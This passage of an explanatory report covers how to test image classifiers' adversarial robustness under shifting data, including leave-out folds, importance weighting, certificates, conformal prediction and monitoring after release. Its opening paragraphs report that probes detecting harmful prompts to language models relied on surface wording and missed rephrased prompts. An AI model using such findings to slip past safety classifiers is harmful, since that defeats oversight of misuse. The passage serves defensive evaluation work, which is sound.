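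Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets, which suggests that these tests didn't require much understanding. The researchers also replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. When the researchers rephrased these prompts without changing their meaning, that share rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied on wording. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

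Training on more sources may help. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes detected at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, while Fomin's, trained on 16 other datasets, detected 91% and 43%. The studies used different classifiers and training data, so the number of sources may not be the only reason for the difference. Fomin's AdvBench detection rate was probably higher because the training data included HarmBench, which is similar.

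The best detector can also depend on the test data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data. But a simple word-based detector was surprisingly competitive on another set designed to be harder. A developer who tests on folds unlike the deployment may therefore pick the wrong detector as well as report the wrong score.

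### Testing whether folds resemble deployment

A buyer can check the folds with unlabelled photographs from the place of use. The buyer takes 4,000 of these and 4,000 of the seller's, trains a classifier on half of each to tell the two sets apart, and tests it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means this classifier found no difference. The standard error is about 0.8 points, so 53% indicates a real but small difference.

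The next step is to measure how accurately the same type of classifier distinguishes each held-out fold from its training folds. For random folds, the accuracy is about 50%. If the classifier distinguishes the buyer's photographs from the seller's with 90% accuracy, random folds are an easier test than deployment. Leave-one-camera-out folds that also give about 90% resemble deployment better.

The classifier may pick up a difference that has no effect on robustness, such as how the cameras compress their files, so all the images should first go through the same resizing and compression. High accuracy also doesn't show how much robustness will fall. Fomin's datasets were all easy to tell apart, but leaving them out lowered robustness by anywhere from 1 to 25 points. The test also compares only the images, so it can't detect that the buyer labels vans as trucks and the seller labels them as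 cars.

If the buyer can label some photographs, the same classifier can help to explain a loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that we can compare performance on the old and new data only for inputs that occur in both. They define a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$. Write $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the average loss on input $x$ with labels from each. Then

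$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

To estimate the averages over $S$, the buyer weights each of the seller's images by $\pi(x)$, the classifier's estimated probability that the image is one of the buyer's, and weights each of the buyer's images by $1 - \pi(x)$. No weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual images can't dominate the result.

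Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland simply had more of the people who were hard to classify in West Virginia, the developer could give such people more weight in training. If similar people had different chances of having a job in the two states, the developer would need labels from Maryland or more information about each person. If the errors came from people rarely seen in West Virginia, the developer should collect data on them. The equation also works with the loss under attack, which is also defined for each input and label.

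### Importance-weighted cross-validation

When the buyer has no labels, importance-weighted cross-validation offers a way to adjust the seller's score. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out error by how much more common that input is in the new data:

$$\widehat{R}_{\mathrm{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\ell_i$$

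For a robustness test, $\ell_i$ is 1 if the classifier gets image $i$ wrong under attack and 0 otherwise. The densities of the old and new inputs are $p$ and $q$, respectively.

Suppose 10% of the seller's photographs show fog, and robust accuracy is 64% on clear images and 24% on foggy ones. The ordinary score is 60%. If 40% of the buyer's photographs show fog, foggy images get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and clear ones 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67, which lowers the score to 48%.

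The method works because the average of $\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\ell$ over the old inputs is $\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell\,p(x)\,dx = \int \ell\,q(x)\,dx$, which is the average loss over the new ones. Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the estimate is almost unbiased for any loss and any type of model. When they used it to choose a setting in a small regression experiment, the chosen models had an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for models chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choices.

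The proof assumes that the correct label for each input hasn't changed, and that the density ratio is known and finite. The old data must therefore include every kind of input found in the new data. If none of the seller's photographs show fog, the adjusted score leaves out how the classifier behaves in fog, whatever weights are used.

Thin overlap between the folds and deployment is nearly as bad as no overlap. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, estimates how many equally weighted images would give the same precision. In the example above, the 10,000 images have an effective sample size of 5,000. If only 10 of them showed fog, each of those 10 would need a weight of 400, and the effective sample size would fall to about 62.

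The developer also has to estimate the density ratio, and can do so with the classifier that tells old images from new ones. If the developer trained it on equal numbers of each, the estimated ratio is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$. But a classifier that is almost always right gives ratios that are either close to zero or very large, so importance weighting works worst when the shift is largest. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates can rise sharply as the number of input features grows, and even a small image has thousands of them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly.

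One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the largest ones less extreme but corrects less of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on unknown features of the problem, such as the severity of the shift. Another compromise is to base the weights on a few properties that are likely to affect robustness, such as fog, brightness and camera type. The result is reliable only if robustness doesn't depend much on other differences between the old and new images.

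The developer should calculate the weights from clean images before attacking the images, because the attack could change how old or new an image looks. Weighting can't correct for attacks that the seller never tried, so those need leave-one-attack-out testing.

### Leaving out a source and an attack together

If both the source and the attack will be new in deployment, the test should leave out one of each at the same time. The developer first groups similar sources together and similar attacks together, then proceeds as follows:

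1. Set aside one source and one attack family, and don't use them for any decision.
2. Pick one of the remaining sources and one of the remaining attack families to leave out.
3. Train a new classifier on the other sources against the other attack families.
4. Choose the checkpoint and settings using validation images from the training sources and attacks from the training families.
5. Attack the left-out source with the left-out family, creating the adversarial examples on the classifier just trained.
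6. Test the left-out source under the training attacks, and held-back images from the training sources under the left-out attack, to see which change did more damage.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other combination.
8. When every decision is final, train one classifier on all the remaining sources against all the remaining families, and test it once on the source and attack set aside in step 1.

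Four sources and four attack families make 16 combinations, so testing them all takes 16 training runs. Setting aside one source and one attack family leaves nine combinations, or ten runs including the final classifier. But each of the nine classifiers trains on only two sources and two attack families, so they probably score lower than the final classifier. A developer with five sources and five attack families can set aside one of each and still test 16 combinations, for a total of 17 runs.

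With the max strategy, which runs every training attack on every image, the ten-run version needs as much attack computation as 21 ordinary adversarial training runs. If that is too much computation, the developer can leave out each source once, each time with a different attack. For the three sources and three attacks that remain, this takes three runs instead of nine. The extra tests in step 6 then become more important, because without them the developer can't tell whether a low score comes from the source or the attack.

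The developer should report the result for every combination. The table gives invented robust accuracies (%) for three cameras and three attack families.

| Left-out camera | $\ell_p$ attacks | Warping | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 22 | 45 |
| B | 38 | 19 | 43 |
| C | 36 | 4 | 40 |

Robustness averages 32% but falls to 4% when an attacker warps images from camera C. Warping is the most damaging attack on all three cameras, and camera C scores lowest under all three attacks. If the two effects simply added up, the row and column averages would predict about 10% for this combination. The score is lower because each effect makes the other worse. In the deepfake study, by contrast, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. A developer therefore can't work out the combined result from separate tests.

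The final classifier from step 8 is the one to ship. If the developer retrains it with the source and attack that were set aside, they create a new classifier that nobody has tested on an unseen source. If they change the method after a poor final score, they need a new source and attack for the next final test.

### Why a few sources leave wide uncertainty

Leaving out four cameras gives only four observations of how the classifier performs on a new camera, however many photographs each camera took. Suppose the four robust accuracies are 52%, 46%, 40% and 30%. Their mean is 42% and their standard deviation about 9.4 points. If these accuracies were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the mean over all such cameras would run from 27% to 57%. For one new camera, such as the buyer's, the 95% prediction interval would run from 9% to 75%. More photographs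 from the same four cameras would hardly narrow either interval.

Fomin's 17 folds give a better but still uncertain estimate. He treats the 105,000 prompts as independent when calculating the 95% confidence interval for the Llama probe's AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, so the interval describes uncertainty about more prompts from the same datasets. The probe's accuracy on the left-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% and averaged 80.6%. If we treat the 17 datasets as the sample instead, the interval for that average is about 72% to 89%.

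A simpler calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the buyer's camera is no more unusual than the four in the test, each of the five is equally likely to be the hardest for the classifier, so there is a one in five chance that the classifier does worse on the buyer's camera than on any of the four. With nine cameras in the test, the chance would be one in ten. In practice, developers test on the cameras they can get, and the buyer's may well be more unusual than any of them.

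## Deciding what the test results support

A seller who has run only the original k-fold test can't promise the buyer a robustness figure, but can make a narrower claim that somebody else could check. "60% robust in five-fold cross-validation" leaves out the images, the attack and the size of the alterations. Suppose the seller used 20-step PGD and the five folds scored between 58% and 62%. The evidence then supports something like this:

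In September 2026, five classifiers trained with our method correctly labelled 60% of 10,000 held-out photographs from our collection under attack (58% to 62% in separate folds). The attacker knew each classifier's weights, used 20-step PGD, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Sampling error is at least one percentage point either way. We have not tested the classifier we ship, any stronger attack, or photographs from any other source.

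The date matters because attacks improve. A guide to attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that researchers have often published defences after weak tests, and that stronger attacks later broke them. It recommends testing with strong adaptive attacks.

With more evidence, a seller can claim, for example, that the shipped classifier scored 41% under AutoAttack on 2,000 photographs from a camera left out of training. A seller who has only used the linear trend to predict a score on new images should call that score a forecast.

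The claim should also state which population the percentage describes. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work on language-model tests, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because the test set is only a sample of that population. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. For the seller, "60% of these photographs" and "60% of photographs like these" are different claims, and neither covers photographs from the buyer's cameras.

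### Choosing a summary

Tests that run several attacks on images from several sources produce a score for each combination of source and attack. The invented scorecard below gives the robust accuracy (%) of three classifiers and the share of attacked images that the buyer expects in each cell.

| Weather and attack | Expected share | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
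| Clear, $\ell_\infty$ | 70 | 58 | 46 | 68 |
| Clear, warping | 10 | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| Fog, $\ell_\infty$ | 15 | 50 | 36 | 40 |
| Fog, warping | 5 | 10 | 28 | 14 |
| Mean | – | 42 | 37 | 38 |
| Worst cell | – | 10 | 28 | 14 |
| Weighted mean | – | 53.6 | 42.8 | 57.3 |

The mean favours A, the worst cell favours B, and the mean weighted by expected use favours C.

The weighted mean suits natural drift, because changes in the weather don't depend on where a classifier is weak. If the expected shares are right, C will correctly label more attacked images than the other classifiers. The buyer can also test other shares. If fog became twice as common and the mix of attacks in each kind of weather stayed the same, C would still lead, with 51.4% of attacked images labeled correctly to A's 50.2%.

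An attacker who can choose both the weather and the method will warp images in fog every time, so the buyer should choose B. The plain mean suits neither situation because it depends on which tests the tester included. Adding another fog test would give fog more weight without making it more common.

Many deployments fall between these cases, since attackers can choose their method but not the weather. The buyer can take each classifier's lowest score on clear images and its lowest on foggy ones, and weight them by how common each kind of weather is. With 80% clear images and 20% fog, A scores 42%, B 36% and C 26.8%. C looked best under the expected mix of attacks, but it is the worst choice if attackers stop following that mix. These figures are upper limits, because union accuracy can be lower than the lowest single score.

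Another compromise is a quantile, such as the score that the classifier exceeds on nine cameras out of ten. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a training method that minimises a quantile of the risk across domains. A buyer with only four cameras cannot estimate such a quantile well.

The cell with the lowest score is also the one most likely to have scored low by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true robust accuracy of 40% in each of 16 cells, and the tester attacks 200 images per cell. The lowest of the 16 scores will be about 34% on average. Before rejecting a classifier over one cell, a tester should test that cell again on fresh images.

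### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Sometimes a tester finds no failures at all, perhaps because the task is easy or the budget small. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994$$

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The Clopper-Pearson method extends the calculation to tests with some failures. Three failures in 300 trials give an upper limit of about 2.6%.

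The limit applies only to future inputs and attacks drawn in the same way as the trials, so a run of successes on clear images gives no limit for foggy ones. The trials must also be independent, and 300 photographs of 15 people aren't 300 independent trials if failures depend on the person.

Random tests can't reliably predict how often a classifier will fail against an attacker who adapts. Suppose 0.5% of possible attempts succeed. A tester who makes 300 random attempts has a 22% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who makes 1,000 random attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The buyer's failure rate could then approach 100% even though the classifier hasn't changed. The attacker can also use the results of failed attempts to choose better ones instead of searching at random.

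### Certificates for individual images

A certificate holds against every alteration within its stated limit, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the tester tried. In randomised smoothing, the limit comes from how often noisy copies of an image get the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, no alteration with an $\ell_2$ length below

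$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58, slightly more than the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Since the classifier can only sample the noise, it has to use a lower confidence limit for $p$, and the guarantee holds with the corresponding confidence.

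Other methods certify $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and their guarantees can be strong on easy images, as with the 93.32% certified on MNIST. But according to NIST's 2025 guide, smoothing lowers accuracy, and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, takes a lot of computation.

If the attacker exceeds the radius or warps the image, the certificate gives no protection. New photographs are less of a problem, because the buyer can compute a certificate for each one without knowing its correct label. However, the certificate shows only that the predicted label is stable, so a classifier that mistakes a van for a truck in fog can have a valid certificate for "truck".

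### Certified accuracy under a shift in the data

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, proved a limit on how far accuracy can fall across a whole collection of images. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change needed to turn the old collection into the new one. Before labelling an image, their classifier makes one random change to it, for example to its colours. If $D$ is the old distribution, $\tilde{D}$ the new one, and the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$, then

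$$\mathrm{Acc}(\tilde{D}) \ge \mathrm{Acc}(D) - \psi(\varepsilon)$$

The function $\psi$ limits how much two images can differ statistically after the random change. Two slightly different shades of red become almost the same mixture of colours, so the classifier must have almost the same average accuracy on both.

For normally distributed noise, $\psi(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{erf}(\varepsilon / (2\sqrt{2}\sigma))$, where erf is the error function. Kumar and colleagues measure colour changes on a scale where doubling the red values counts as 1. With $\sigma = 10$, one of the settings they used, a shift with an average size of 1 can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

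For some changes, the limit doesn't depend on the size of the shift. If the classifier first rotates every hue by a completely random angle, it can't distinguish an image from a hue-shifted copy. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any hue shift. Using a different kind of random change, they certified 87.1% under any colour shift. Their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

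The theorem also covers an attacker whose average $\ell_2$ change per image is limited, and who can skip difficult images and change easy ones more. This is more realistic than an attacker with the same limit on every image, but the bound weakens quickly. With pixel noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, an average change of 0.25 could lower accuracy by up to 19.7 points.

The theorem guarantees nothing if no colour change can turn any of the old images into one of the new ones, because the distance is then infinite. A colour certificate therefore doesn't cover a new viewpoint or fog. The distance is also infinite if the proportions of the correct labels change, even slightly. If trucks rise from 10% to 15% of the buyer's traffic, the theorem no longer applies directly, though the seller could certify accuracy for each class separately. These certificates are most useful for a buyer who knows how the images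 will change, such as one replacing a camera sensor with another that has a different colour balance.

### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

Conformal prediction lets the classifier return several labels when it is unsure. The developer takes held-out images with known labels and gives each a score that is high when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct label. The developer then sets a threshold just above about 95% of these scores. For a new image, the classifier scores each possible label the same way and returns every label that scores below the threshold. The returned labels include the correct one at least 95% of the time on average, provided the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

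Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, showed how much coverage depends on the source of the data, even without an attacker. On a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, prediction sets designed to contain the correct label 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time. On ImageNet-V2, coverage was 80% instead of 90%.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold enough to cover every shift up to a chosen size $\rho$. They measure the shift by how much the relative frequencies of the scores change. For one such measure, the chi-squared divergence with $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, a threshold that covers a share $\beta$ of the old scores covers at least

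$$g_\rho(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

of the new ones. The developer chooses $\beta$ to make this equal to the coverage they want.

Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage and has plenty of held-out images, 10% of them showing fog. If fog rises to 14% and nothing else changes, the shift is at most about 0.01, and a threshold that covers 93.5% of the held-out scores is enough. If fog rises to 40%, the shift could be as large as 0.5, and the threshold has to cover 99.2% of them. If the developer sets the threshold for a shift of 0.01 and the actual shift is 0.5, the guaranteed coverage drops to about 69%. The guarantee weakens gradually beyond the chosen limit, whereas a per-image certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius.

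Nobody can be sure of $\rho$ before deployment. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it by searching the held-out data for large subsets with poor coverage, a method they describe as a heuristic. On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, it gave better coverage than the standard method, and its prediction sets weren't substantially larger. A developer who allows for a very large shift will get sets with too many labels to be of much use.

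If the classifier will face attackers, the developer should calculate the scores on attacked images. The guarantee then covers other attacks only if they keep the distribution of scores within $\rho$, and an attacker who knows the threshold will try to push the scores past it. A prediction set can also be wrong even when it contains only one label.

### Guidance from standards bodies

Recent official guidance gives the buyer little help in judging adversarial tests. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes both adversarial probing and the interpretation of results from its scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on language models and describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon,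 a more general framework that covers statistical machine-learning models as well as language models. It is meant to assess real-world outcomes and adapt to different applications.

European standards are also unfinished. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft part on accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate part of the same series. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, went to national members for comment in May. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to choose formal proof techniques and apply them to neural networks. A buyer can't yet rely on a certificate of compliance in place of the test details, so the contract should specify the threat model, attacks and data.

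### Testing after release

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draw on three workshops and 87 papers to explain why testing has to continue after release. Tests before release are mostly run in controlled settings, without the changing conditions of real use. Their report focuses on generative AI, but they consider the ideas relevant to other machine learning. They found that best practices are still at an early stage. They list drift detection as an unsolved problem and how often to monitor as an open question.

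The most direct evidence comes from labelled samples of live traffic. Each month, the buyer could pick 400 images at random, have people label them, and measure accuracy on the originals and on copies attacked offline. At 60% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a 10-point fall would usually be obvious.

However, a random sample can easily miss real attacks. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including any. The buyer should also examine suspicious cases, such as long runs of nearly identical images from one user, but exclude them from the accuracy estimate because they aren't typical.

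Drift alarms don't need labels, so they can run more often than tests that do. One option is to repeat the test for a difference between datasets each week, comparing recent images with the training images. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year. Other alarms will come from harmless changes, and adversarial images that look ordinary may not trigger an alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to label more images before deciding whether to withdraw the classifier.

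The buyer should repeat the attack tests whenever the developer retrains the classifier, changes the image preprocessing, or learns of a relevant new attack. These tests should use recent live images and the current weights. A classifier that passed in January may fail in June because the images have changed, attacks have improved, or both. Running January's attack on June's images helps to distinguish these causes.

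The buyer and seller should agree on conditions for withdrawal before release, when neither is under pressure to keep the system running. Suppose they set the minimum robust accuracy at 35% and test 400 images a month. If they withdraw the classifier only when the whole 95% confidence interval is below 35%, the measured score has to fall to about 30%. Where an error could injure someone, it makes sense to use a stricter rule and withdraw the classifier when any part of the interval is below 35%, which happens once the score falls just under 40%. A repeatable attack that works outside the laboratory should also trigger withdrawal, even if the monthly average hasn't changed.

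For less serious doubts, the system can send individual cases to a person. Reasonable triggers include a prediction set with more than one label, a certified radius that is too small, and an image from an untested camera. If a system handles 20,000 images a day and sends 5% of them for review, people have to check 1,000 images a day, which takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. An attacker could flood the reviewers with doubtful images, so the buyer also has to decide what happens when the queue is full. For a system that controls access to a building, the safe choice is to keep the door locked until someone has reviewed the image.
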